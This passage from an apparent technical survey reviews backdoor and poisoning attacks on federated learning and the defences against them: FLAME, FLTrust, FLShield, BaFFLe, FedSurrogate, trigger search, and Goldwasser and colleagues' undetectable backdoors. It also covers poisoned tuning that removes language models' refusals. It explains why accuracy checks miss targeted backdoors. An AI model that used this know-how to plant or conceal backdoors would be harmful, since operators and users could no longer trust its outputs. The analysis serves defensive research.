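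In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Krum and FreqFed, a method that looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept attack success close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but failed when most did. These results are more favourable than the paper's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. FreqFed did much worse in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the clients' data were less alike, which presumably made an unusual update harder to recognise.

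Another option is to filter the data on each device. *FedDetox* (2026) proposes this for honest clients that unknowingly hold unsafe text, but a malicious client could switch the filter off.

### Backdoor absorption

Honest training often weakens a backdoor after the attacker leaves, as in the keyboard experiments. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) call this absorption in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* and ask whether a model's owner can rely on it. In their setting, the owner hands the model to one outside trainer at a time instead of using federated averaging. Each trainer performs a single step, which the owner can check by recomputing it.

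They describe the contest with three quantities. Each step goes to a malicious trainer with probability $p$ and to an honest one with probability $q = 1-p$. The attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to install the backdoor, which then survives up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row. Any malicious step in that time restores it to full strength. The expected time until honest training removes the backdoor is

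$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

In the long run, the backdoor is active for a fraction $\mu_A/(\mu_A+\mu_R)$ of the time, where $\mu_R$ is the expected time the attacker needs to reinstall it. If honest steps leave a partly installed backdoor intact, $\mu_R$ is $1/p$. If one honest step erases all partial progress, $\mu_R$ is $1/p^\tau$.

Seddik and colleagues estimated $\tau$ as 2 and $\pi$ as 27 in their experiment, so the backdoor was quick to install and slow to fade. According to the formulas, with these values the backdoor would work between 64 and 95 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of trainers were malicious, and between 0.3 and 25 per cent of the time if 1 per cent were. Absorption alone is therefore weak protection unless attackers are rare.

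The experiment used ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with a small mark as the trigger. Half of the 100 trainers were malicious. The results below were measured after 10,000 steps.

| Training | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Single trainer | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| Absorption only | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| Absorption, with 10% of steps checked | 7.20% | 80.06% |

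Absorption by itself made almost no difference. The improvement came from adding the checks, which Seddik and colleagues simulated with an assumed detection rate of 90 per cent. Each time a check catches a trainer, the owner rejects the step and cuts the trainer's selection weight by a fifth, so a trainer caught ten times has about a tenth of its original weight. They estimate the checks add 2.8 per cent to training time.

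A federated server cannot recompute a client's step, because it lacks the client's data. Seddik and colleagues suggest that their approach could be extended to other kinds of distributed training, but they did not test it on a language model or under federated averaging.

### From simulations to working systems

Ye and colleagues simulated all their clients on one graphics card, and most of their tests used 5,000 training examples in total. They did not test a share of malicious clients below one in ten. A group of ten companies could have one dishonest member, but the same share of a phone app's users would be far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

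The models in these studies have at most about 8 billion weights, and several started without safety training. The attack might have a different effect on a model that already refuses harmful requests, although Chen and colleagues' results with Llama-2-7B-Chat suggest that earlier safety training is not enough to prevent it. The safety scores reported here are for the tuned model alone, so they do not measure how many harmful answers would reach users of a service that also screens requests and answers with a separate model, such as Llama Guard.

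## Why accuracy checks miss a targeted attack

An operator normally decides whether a new model is good enough by measuring its accuracy on a validation set. Most of the successful attacks described so far barely changed this figure, mainly because a model can be wrong about every input the attacker cares about and still be right about nearly everything in the validation set.

### How far accuracy can fall

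Let $p$ be the share of test inputs that the attacker targets. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on those inputs and on all others:

$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{other}} + p\,A_{\text{target}}$$

If the attack leaves the other answers unchanged, only the last term moves. At worst, the model goes from getting every targeted input right to getting every one wrong, so

$$A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}} = p\,\big(A_{\text{target, before}} - A_{\text{target, after}}\big) \le p$$

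For example, if one test message in 1,000 comes from a certain bank, a filter that starts misclassifying all of that bank's mail loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

A backdoor does not lower accuracy on ordinary data if its trigger, such as a rare string of letters, never occurs in that data. Accuracy on ordinary data stays the same even if a spammer later puts the string into every message.

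For the same reason, a helpfulness test misses a language model's loss of refusals. The test contains no harmful requests, so $p$ is zero.

In practice, many attacks do change some other answers, and most of the better checks depend on noticing this.

### Two examples

Suppose a spam filter labels 98 per cent of 10,000 test messages correctly, and an attacker targets 20 of them. The largest possible fall is 0.2 points. The standard error of the measured accuracy, which is the typical error from testing a random sample, is

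$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{10{,}000}} = 0.0014$$

or 0.14 points. Two equally good filters, each tested on its own sample of 10,000, would differ by 0.2 points or more about three times in ten.

Testing the old and new filters on the same messages removes much of this noise, because only messages they classify differently affect the comparison. If the only answers to change were those for the 20 targeted messages, all from right to wrong, the attack would be obvious. But honest training in the same round usually changes other answers too. Suppose it corrects 50 errors and introduces 50 others, so that the new filter has 70 new errors and 50 corrections in total. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about $\sqrt{120}$, or 11, so a difference of 20 is suspicious but not conclusive. The operator would learn more by reading the 70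 messages and looking for something that 20 of them share.

A rarer target may be missing from the test set altogether. With a share of one in 100,000, the same as in the airline example, the chance that 10,000 random messages contain none is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

Testing both filters on the same messages does not help in that case, because the comparison can reveal a changed answer only on messages in the test set. The operator would need about 300,000 random messages for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one targeted message. At 98 per cent accuracy, the filter would also misclassify about 6,000 other messages in that set.

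The per-client accuracy check in the sandal experiment likewise cannot reveal errors on inputs that the validation set lacks.

### Relabelling a whole class

An attack on a whole class is much easier to find. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested an attack in which malicious clients relabel all their pictures of dogs as cats and then train normally. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have ten equally common classes, so $p$ is 0.1. Fifty clients held similar mixtures of pictures, and five of the clients took part in each of 200 rounds. The share of malicious clients ranged from 2 to 50 per cent.

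Recall is the share of a class that the model labels correctly. The table gives the average fall in recall for dogs over ten runs. The last column divides that fall by ten to show how much overall accuracy would fall if no other answers changed.

| Malicious clients | Fall in recall for dogs | Resulting fall in accuracy, other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 4% | 3.2 points | 0.3 points |
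| 10% | 7.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 25.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 49.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 40% | 69.2 points | 6.9 points |

When 40 per cent of clients were malicious, the model recognised no dogs. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent, although the missed dogs alone should have lowered it by 6.9. The model must therefore have improved on other pictures, most likely cats, since a model that answers "cat" more readily gets more cats right. A similar offset made the dictionary attack on SpamBayes look milder than it was.

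Tolpegin and colleagues measured this offset in a separate comparison, apparently with 10 per cent malicious clients. Recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs, rose by 3.0 for cats, and changed by only 0.2 in total for the other eight classes. The fall for dogs differs from the 7.9 in the table, and the paper does not explain why. These changes lower overall accuracy by about 0.3 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.4 for a test on 10,000 pictures. The standard error for the 1,000 dogs alone is about 1.5 points, so a fall of 6.1 is clearly detectable.

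The timing of the test also matters. In runs where the attack began after round 75, the final model recognised 57.5 per cent of dogs if at least one malicious client took part in the last round, and 73.1 per cent if none did. A good result from an earlier round is therefore weak evidence about the version the operator releases.

If the server can see individual updates, it can look for this attack directly. Tolpegin and colleagues took the part of each update that affects the output for the suspected class and reduced it to two numbers. The malicious clients formed a visibly separate group even when they were 2 per cent of all clients. However, all clients had similar data, which makes honest updates unusually alike.

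### Errors within a class

Measuring recall by class requires labelled examples of every class, and it can still miss an attack that affects only a small part of a class, just as overall accuracy can miss an attack on a small part of the whole test set. If an attacker targets one dog in 1,000, recall for dogs falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Sun and colleagues' attack on the 7s of a few chosen writers would likewise have little effect on recall for all 7s.

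An operator can divide the data further, for instance by writer, sender or language. If one of the groups matches the attacker's target exactly, even a small sample can reveal the attack. For example, a filter that made one error on 50 messages from the targeted bank before the attack would get all 50 wrong after it.

Choosing the group is difficult. Dividing 10,000 messages into 200 equal groups leaves 50 in each, and at 98 per cent accuracy the standard error for a group is about 2 points. If the operator flags any group whose result would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time, a clean filter will produce about ten false alarms. The groups may also fail to isolate the targeted messages. For example, dividing messages by sender would not reveal a backdoor triggered by a phrase that many senders use.

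It therefore makes sense to collect inputs that would be especially harmful to get wrong, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Fifty photographs of one airline's aircraft would reveal the backdoor in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but only if someone thought to test that airline.

### Clients that vote on the new model

Clients in a federation hold far more varied data than the server does. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses the clients' data to check each new global model without collecting that data.

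1. The server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen clients.
2. For each class, every client measures how many of its examples of that class the model gets wrong, and how many other examples the model wrongly puts in that class.
3. The client calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next, and votes against the new model if the latest change is unusual compared with earlier ones.
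4. If at least a set number of clients vote against the new model, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

With ten classes, each change is a list of 20 numbers. The client uses a standard outlier measure that compares how isolated the newest list is with how isolated its neighbours are. The check needs only the finished global model, so it works under secure aggregation.

Andreina and colleagues tested it against model replacement by a single client. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and none of the checking clients had such pictures. On handwriting data, the attacker relabelled a whole class. The table gives results for client votes alone, where rejecting a model took five votes. The ranges cover different divisions of the data between clients and server.

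| Earlier changes in the comparison | CIFAR-10: clean models rejected | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | Handwriting: clean models rejected | Handwriting: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

A history of 20 changes worked well on both collections, but Andreina and colleagues chose this length after seeing the results. A real operator would have to set it without knowing what attack to expect. With a history of ten, the check missed every attack on handwriting, even though the attack affected a whole class. Each setting was also tested on only 15 poisoned updates, three in each of five runs, and a check that misses none of 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 18 per cent.

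The clients' data made a difference. When the server checked alone, with the same history of 20, it wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean models on CIFAR-10. With two of the three data divisions, it also missed a third of the updates that an attacker had adapted to pass the test on the attacker's own data. Client votes missed 11 per cent of these adapted updates with one division and none with the others. The attacker cannot predict exactly how a poisoned model will behave on data it has never seen.

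Malicious clients can also vote. Up to half of the honest clients voted wrongly in some cases, and Andreina and colleagues estimate that the check can then tolerate at most three malicious voters among the ten.

Kabir and colleagues go too far in objecting that *BaFFLe* cannot detect targeted attacks that leave overall performance intact. The check compares errors class by class, and it detected the striped-background attack even though no voter had examples of it. But it did so only through the attack's side effects on other pictures. If an attack produces no unusual change in the voters' errors, they have no reason to reject the model. The check also worked on a less mature model, missing only one of the subsequent poisoned updates when it began at round 530, as the model was starting to stabilise. But all these tests used model replacement, which installs a backdoor in a single round,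 so they do not show whether the check would detect one that develops gradually.

Kabir and colleagues also point out that rejecting the whole global model could halt training. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious and each round uses ten clients, about two thirds of rounds include at least one malicious client. Whenever the check detected an attack, the server would have to discard all the honest clients' work from that round.

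### Checking groups of updates

Kabir and colleagues designed *FLShield* to remove malicious updates before averaging and keep the rest. Clients test combined models rather than each client's model separately, because other clients might be able to reconstruct a client's training pictures from its individual model. A model trained on one client's data may also perform poorly even if that client is honest.

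In one version, the server sorts similar updates into clusters and averages each cluster. In the other, it builds one model for each client, giving that client's update a quarter of the weight and a mixture of similar updates the rest. For each class $i$, the validating clients calculate how much the combined model $E$ improves on the previous global model $G$:

$$L_i = \text{mean over examples of class } i \text{ of } \big[\ell(G;x,y) - \ell(E;x,y)\big]$$

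The server discards unusual reports, averages the others, and ranks the combined models by how well each does on its worst class. It keeps the better half, limits the size of the updates that went into those models, and averages them.

The loss can reveal damage before the model gives any wrong answers. If the probability the model assigns to the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its answer is still right, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. In an experiment with relabelled data, Kabir and colleagues found that no malicious combined models passed a check based on the loss, and recall for the targeted class was 89 per cent. When they used accuracy by class instead, 26 per cent of the malicious models passed and recall was 25 per cent. *BaFFLe* also uses errors by class but did much better in its own tests, perhaps because one boosted update changes the model more abruptly than ordinary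 training on relabelled data.

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 when 40 per cent of clients are malicious. FLTrust is a defence that compares clients' updates with an update the server trains on its own clean data. The last row shows what would happen if the server could remove every malicious update without error.

| Defence | Relabelled class: recall | Relabelled class: accuracy | Split mark: attack success | Split mark: accuracy |
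|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 76.2% | 66.3% | 78.9% |
| FLTrust | 57.2% | 73.8% | 20.2% | 77.5% |
| FLAME | 48.9% | 72.9% | 4.7% | 78.8% |
| FLShield, clusters | 81.1% | 79.0% | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| FLShield, one model per client | 83.6% | 78.7% | 1.7% | 77.9% |
| Perfect removal | 83.6% | 78.8% | 2.8% | 79.1% |

Without a defence, the split-mark backdoor worked on two thirds of the marked pictures, yet accuracy was only 0.1 points lower than with perfect removal. FLAME stopped the backdoor but not the relabelling, so a defence that stops one targeted attack may not stop another.

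*FLShield* also cut the success of an edge-case backdoor from 86 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent, about the same as perfect removal. This is surprising because ordinary validation data should contain few or no such inputs. Kabir and colleagues' explanation is that each poisoned example takes the place of an ordinary one in training, so the malicious model improves less on the main task than honest models do. In their tests with a split mark, an attacker who used few enough poisoned examples to rank in the better half no longer installed a working backdoor, even with no defence.

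That explanation assumes malicious clients have about as much ordinary data as honest ones. This assumption may matter less near the end of training, when honest updates hardly improve the model either, leaving a smaller gap between honest and malicious updates to detect.

*FLShield* needs an honest majority and a way to combine selected clients' updates. Ordinary secure aggregation does not provide the latter, so Kabir and colleagues propose a different cryptographic protocol. They designed *FLShield* for classification and consider it hard to extend to tasks such as generating text, so it does not yet offer a check for the language models in the previous section.

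### Searching for a trigger

Instead of testing the model on ordinary inputs, an operator can search for a trigger. One way is to look for a small mark $t$ that makes the model give the same label $c$ to many different pictures:

$$\min_t \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w;\, x_i \oplus t,\, c) \;+\; \mu\,\lVert t\rVert$$

The first term rewards marks that produce the label $c$, and the second penalises large ones, with $\mu$ setting the balance. The operator repeats the search for every label and looks for one that needs an unusually small mark. The search needs only the global model's weights and some ordinary pictures, so secure aggregation does not prevent it.

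The search assumes that the attacker used a mark that works on many pictures. It would not find the mislabelled sandal, which had no trigger, and it is poorly suited to aircraft in an airline's colours, where the trigger is part of the object. It can also raise false alarms. In Dao and colleagues' comparison, some carefully optimised marks made a clean model misclassify pictures up to 60 per cent of the time.

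There are far more candidate phrases than anyone could test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of four words, the length of "pasta from Astoria is". A search guided by the model's weights could skip most of them, but the operator would still have to know which answers are suspicious. A keyboard that suggests "delicious" after the name of a restaurant may have learned to do so from what people ordinarily write.

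### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result, from cryptography. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model as it likes but does not have the key.

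Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered model $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model $h$. For every test $T$ that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size parameter $n$), the difference

$$\big|\Pr[T(h)=1] - \Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\big|$$

has to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only submit inputs and read the answers. White-box undetectability also covers tests that examine the model's weights.

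Their black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest and, if they do, overrides the normal answer. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so $p$ is effectively zero.

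This construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who reads the weights cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key. However, they might notice the component that checks signatures, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable in general.

The white-box construction applies to a special kind of network with one hidden layer. The weights $g_i$ of that layer are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

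$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The company trains on the correct data with the correct program, but draws the fixed weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts each term by about half a period. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign and the answer flips. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, based on a different problem that is assumed to be hard.

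### Why ordinary backdoors may still be detectable

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their theorems rule out any efficient method that detects every backdoor, but some backdoors may still be detectable.

The constructions also give the attacker more control than a federated client has. The company in the example delivers the finished model, or at least chooses all its random weights. In federated learning, the server chooses the network's structure and starting weights, and other clients also train it. A client cannot add a component that checks signatures, although it might try to produce similar behaviour within the existing network. The white-box proofs do not cover networks in which training changes every layer.

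Goldwasser and colleagues show that a company can build a network whose backdoor survives any amount of further training, because training no longer changes the network's weights. In a federation, every honest client that trained such a network by the usual method would send back an update of zero, which the server would detect even under secure aggregation.

Backdoors installed through poisoned data probably do not meet the definition either. Goldwasser and colleagues write that such attacks are likely to be detectable, based on existing statistical methods that look for traces of poisoning. The same distinction appears in the title of a later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). But a backdoor that is detectable in theory may still escape every check an operator has time to run.

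One defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse works without detecting the backdoor. It runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This can cancel a trigger that is much smaller than the noise, but too much noise also spoils ordinary answers. The method would do little against the sunglasses or airline backdoors, because their triggers are large and natural parts of the picture.

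*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that provably weaken or remove even undetectable backdoors, using only the model's answers and not its weights. But they depend on an assumption about the task. One method, for example, requires that a few simple wave-like functions can largely describe the pattern of correct labels, and an operator may have no way of knowing whether this is true of spam or traffic signs.

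## Telling an attacker from an unusual honest client

An attacker with a rare target can look to the server like a clinic that treats a rare disease. Both train on examples that hardly any other client has, so both may send updates far from the average. Even honest clients have somewhat different objectives, because each minimises the loss on its own data.

### Intent and correct labels

Unlike the clinic, whose labels are correct, the attacker wants the model to give certain wrong answers and usually has some false labels. But in some of the earlier cases, a client has bad intent or false labels but not both.

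| | Correct labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A clinic with rare patients | A home gateway that records malware traffic as normal |
| Malicious | A spammer whose dictionary messages users rightly mark as spam | A client that labels its own spam as legitimate |

A phone keyboard's next-word prediction may have no correct label. "Delicious" is a reasonable word after "pasta from Astoria is", and an advertiser's client differs only in purpose from the client of someone who likes the restaurant.

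The server observes neither property, because the examples and their labels stay on the device and an update does not record why a client sent it. In the linear filter from the section on spam, one example changes a weight in proportion to $(p-y)\,x_j$. Suppose one clinic has 50 patients with a blood marker that no other client has seen, and all 50 are ill. A malicious client could invent 50 such patients for a harmless marker. All else being equal, the two clients would change the weights of their respective markers by the same amount.

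A rule that uses only the updates therefore cannot accept the honest client's update and reject the attacker's. A defence needs something more, such as an honest majority, clean data of its own, observations from other clients, or a limit on what any client can do.

### Keeping the largest group

The defence in *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) runs in each round and relies on most clients being honest.

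1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates. Boosting does not change this angle.
2. It looks for a group of similar updates that contains more than half of the clients, and discards the rest.
3. It finds the median length of all the updates and shortens any accepted update that is longer.
4. It averages the accepted updates and adds random noise to each weight, in proportion to the median length.

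The median is a safe limit if most clients are honest, because it then lies within the range of honest updates' lengths. It also falls as training converges and honest updates get shorter. Nguyen and colleagues expect the grouping to remove the malicious clients with the most distinctive updates, so that a small amount of noise can counter the rest.

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME on four image collections with 20 clients whose data differed, four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLAME cut the average attack success rate from 82 to 1.8 per cent. But accuracy fell from 90.1 to 83.3 per cent, and FLAME discarded about 32 per cent of honest clients.

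FLAME discarded between 31.4 and 32.0 per cent of honest clients on all four collections. Its rule for accepting clients could explain why the share hardly varied. With 20 clients, the accepted group must have at least 11 members. If FLAME accepts exactly 11 clients, all honest, it discards the other five of the 16 honest clients, or 31 per cent, even if nothing about them is unusual. In a separate test where all clients had similar data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 3.6 points lower with FLAME than with no defence.

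Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence. But FLAME can fail even against an attack not adapted to it. Syros and colleagues ran the same attack against seven existing defences, using the ten training configurations described in the first section. No defence worked in all ten configurations, and FLAME failed when clients used a low learning rate.

### Noise and differential privacy

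Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much one participant can affect a result. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one element and any set $R$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in R] + \delta$$

The definition protects against a malicious client only if "one element" means everything that a client contributes, not just one example. $R$ can then be the set of models that label a certain sandal as a sneaker. Suppose that honest training produces such a model 1 per cent of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is negligible. One malicious client can raise the probability to at most 1.65 per cent, whatever it knows about the defence. If ten clients work together, the factor $e^{0.5}$ becomes $e^{5}$, or about 148,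 which puts the limit above 100 per cent and makes it useless.

The clinic faces the same limit. Let $R$ be the set of models that recognise its rare disease. If no other client has patients with the disease, the clinic can raise the probability of getting a model in $R$ from 1 per cent to at most 1.65 per cent.

Strong guarantees take a lot of noise. If $s$ is the furthest that one client can move the average, a standard method adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation of

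$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

With 1,000 clients in a round and updates of length at most 1, $s$ is 0.001. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.0097 per weight. In a model with a million weights, the noise then has a total length of about 9.7, while the average honest update has length at most 1. Giving the same guarantee over many rounds, rather than just one, takes more noise.

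In practice, researchers use much less noise and test whether it works. It did not stop Yoo and Kwak's rare-word attack, for example.

Nguyen and colleagues call a model "backdoor-free" if it is differentially private and has the corresponding noise. But their theorem gives no upper bound on $\varepsilon$, and with a large $\varepsilon$ the inequality allows almost any change. They prove their argument only for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks.

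### Trust based on a small clean dataset

The server can also collect some examples itself. In the method of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server trains on this clean set in every round, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It gives each client a trust score based on the angle between the two updates:

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

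The server rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$, which removes the effect of boosting, and then averages the updates using the trust scores as weights.

Suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 0). A typical client that sends (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8. If the clinic's rare patients affect only the second weight, the clinic sends (0, 1), scores 0 and has no influence. An attacker that combines ordinary training with a harmful change might send (0.8, −0.6) and also score 0.8. The score measures agreement with the server's data, so it is informative about rare patients only if that data includes some.

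With fewer than 100 clean examples, FLTrust kept the error rate on handwritten digits at 4 per cent when 60 per cent of clients were malicious, the same as plain averaging without an attack. A defence that relies on the majority of clients could not do this. But the clients in this test held similar mixtures of digits, so none were like the clinic.

Cao and colleagues also designed an attack against FLTrust, and the defence withstood it. That attack was untargeted, so the result does not show how well FLTrust would resist a targeted attacker who knows how it works. Syros and colleagues found that targeted backdoors were difficult to detect with FLTrust because the malicious updates deviated so little.

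The supporting proof assumes that all clients' data and the clean set come from the same distribution. It bounds how far the learned weights can be from the best ones, and the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to clean examples. For a million weights and 100 clean examples, that square root is 100, so the bound is loose. As with Krum, a model close to a good one can still give a wrong answer for one input.

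Researchers disagree about how easy it is to obtain the clean data. Cao and colleagues point out that Google created such a set by having employees type on its keyboard. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that a server-side dataset contradicts the privacy aim of federated learning. That seems too strong when the server uses its own examples, since it takes nothing from the clients. A better, practical objection is that a hundred examples are unlikely to include rare cases.

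Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker who trains for both the main task and a backdoor sends updates statistically similar to honest ones, and that the remaining differences shrink near convergence. Their server therefore rebuilds each client's model and trains it on clean data to forget the main task. The weights behind a backdoor have little effect on clean inputs, so a backdoored model should forget faster. In an illustration with six clients, the two malicious models had much higher losses during forgetting.

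An unusual honest model may also forget differently, so the server first mixes each client's update with the average, using a mixing weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\,\Delta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\bar\Delta$$

This makes honest models more alike. It presumably weakens the traces of a backdoor too, so the server has to choose $\lambda$ with care.

### What filtering costs honest clients

In 2020, Wang and colleagues found that strict defences that partly stopped edge-case backdoors also excluded honest clients with diverse data. They called this exclusion highly unfair. It can also help the attacker, because a client that holds correctly labelled photographs of the targeted aircraft may look unusual even though its training works against the backdoor.

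Hu and colleagues point out that a filter sensitive enough to catch stealthy attacks also flags honest clients with unusual data. Their method, FAROS, adjusts the sensitivity in each round, raising it when the updates are similar and lowering it when they are spread out. They acknowledge that a wide spread can come from either an aggressive attack or differences among honest clients' data. The spread alone therefore does not show which clients deserve more tolerance.

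*FedSurrogate* is an attempt to reduce false alarms. It finds the layers of the network in which the clients disagree most and groups the clients by those layers alone. It then looks again at both accepted and suspected clients, using scores that it accumulates over several rounds. (The paper describes a high score as a sign of honesty, but its algorithm clears the suspects with low scores.)

For the remaining suspects, the server replaces the disputed layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result 0.3 of the normal weight. A wrongly flagged clinic can still contribute something, but the server discards the layers in which it may differ most from other clients.

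The table shows the CIFAR-10 results from the tests described above, with accuracy and attack success averaged over three attacks. It includes a shortened version of Snowball, another defence that groups clients.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 81.9% | – |
| FLAME | 83.3% | 1.8% | 31.9% |
| Snowball | 54.9% | 5.1% | 87.6% |
| FLShield | 89.9% | 76.0% | 5–9% |
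| FedSurrogate | 87.7% | 1.8% | 5–9% |

FLShield, which checks combined models on clients' data, did far better in Kabir and colleagues' own experiments, so its performance depends heavily on the set-up. FedSurrogate flagged between 1.1 and 9.1 per cent of honest clients on all four datasets.

Abacha and colleagues claim that FedSurrogate has the lowest rate of false alarms for every combination of data and attack, but their results do not support this. Some defences flagged fewer honest clients because they detected almost nothing. But in one test on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, an older method called FoolsGold caught 99.8 per cent of malicious clients and flagged 1.0 per cent of honest ones, while FedSurrogate flagged 7.9 per cent of honest clients.

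Abacha and colleagues also tested FedSurrogate against three attacks by someone who knew how it works, two of which they designed. None had a success rate above 2.6 per cent. The worst raised the share of honest clients flagged to 16.4 per cent and lowered accuracy to 84.7 per cent, so the main harm was to honest clients.

The defence assumes an honest majority but failed before half the clients were malicious. Attack success rose from 15 per cent when 40 per cent of clients were malicious to 75 per cent when 45 per cent were. The main tests all used small square marks as triggers and did not include edge cases, where honest clients with rare data matter most.

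A filter's average false-alarm rate does not show whether it flags different honest clients each round or the same ones. If it flags one honest client in 16 at random, each of them misses an occasional round, but if it flags the same clinic every round, the model may never learn about that clinic's patients.

Even a low false-positive rate is a problem when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 phones are malicious, and a filter catches all ten but also flags 1.1 per cent of the honest phones. That is about 1,100 honest phones, so fewer than one flagged phone in 100 is malicious. The operator of a 20-hospital network could ask a flagged hospital about its patients and labels, but nobody can do that for 1,100 anonymous phones in every round.

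### Comparing what several observers find

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct some false alarms in training without a central server, where each participant exchanges updates directly with its neighbours. Each neighbour searches a received update for a small mark that makes the model give a particular label. If most of a participant's pictures belong to one class, its honest update also pushes the model towards that class's label, so the search may report a backdoor that does not exist.

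The observers then compare the triggers they found. A real trigger looks similar to all of them because they are tracing the same one, while false triggers differ because each depends on the observer's own data. A participant rejects an update only if enough of the sender's other neighbours have found a similar trigger.

In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, their method cut attack success from over 70 per cent to below 7 per cent. Accuracy stayed within 5 points of an ideal defence given the attackers' identities. They assume that the attacker knows the method and has accomplices who may lie when other participants ask for confirmation. The method needs enough honest neighbours and looks for a small patch, so it would not suit a backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase.

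### A separate model for each client

An unusual client may not need the same model as everyone else. In *Ditto* (2020), the clients train a global model $w$ together, and each client also trains a personal model $v_k$ by minimising

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the model to the client's own data, and the second keeps it close to the global model. Suppose the clinic's loss for some weight $v$ is $\tfrac12(v-1)^2$, which is lowest at $v = 1$, and the global value is 0. The personal value is then 0.91 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.09 with $\lambda = 10$.

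This approach aims to improve both fairness and robustness. The server can use a strict aggregation rule for $w$, and a clinic that the rule excludes can still adapt the result to its patients. *Ditto* reports accuracy similar to or better than other recent methods for personal models, with slightly less variation. However, a second clinic with only a few such patients would gain little from the first clinic's data, even though clinics usually train together to benefit from each other's data.

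Also, personal training corrects a poisoned model only where the client's data contradict the attack. If a weight does not affect the client's loss, the second term is smallest when the personal model copies the global value. In the toy spam filter, the rare word's weight of −4.8 would pass unchanged into the personal filter of every user who has never seen the word.

### Voting among separately trained models

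*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) limits the influence of malicious clients without trying to identify them. It divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group and has the models vote on every input. If each client belongs to only one group, a malicious client can corrupt at most one vote on each input.

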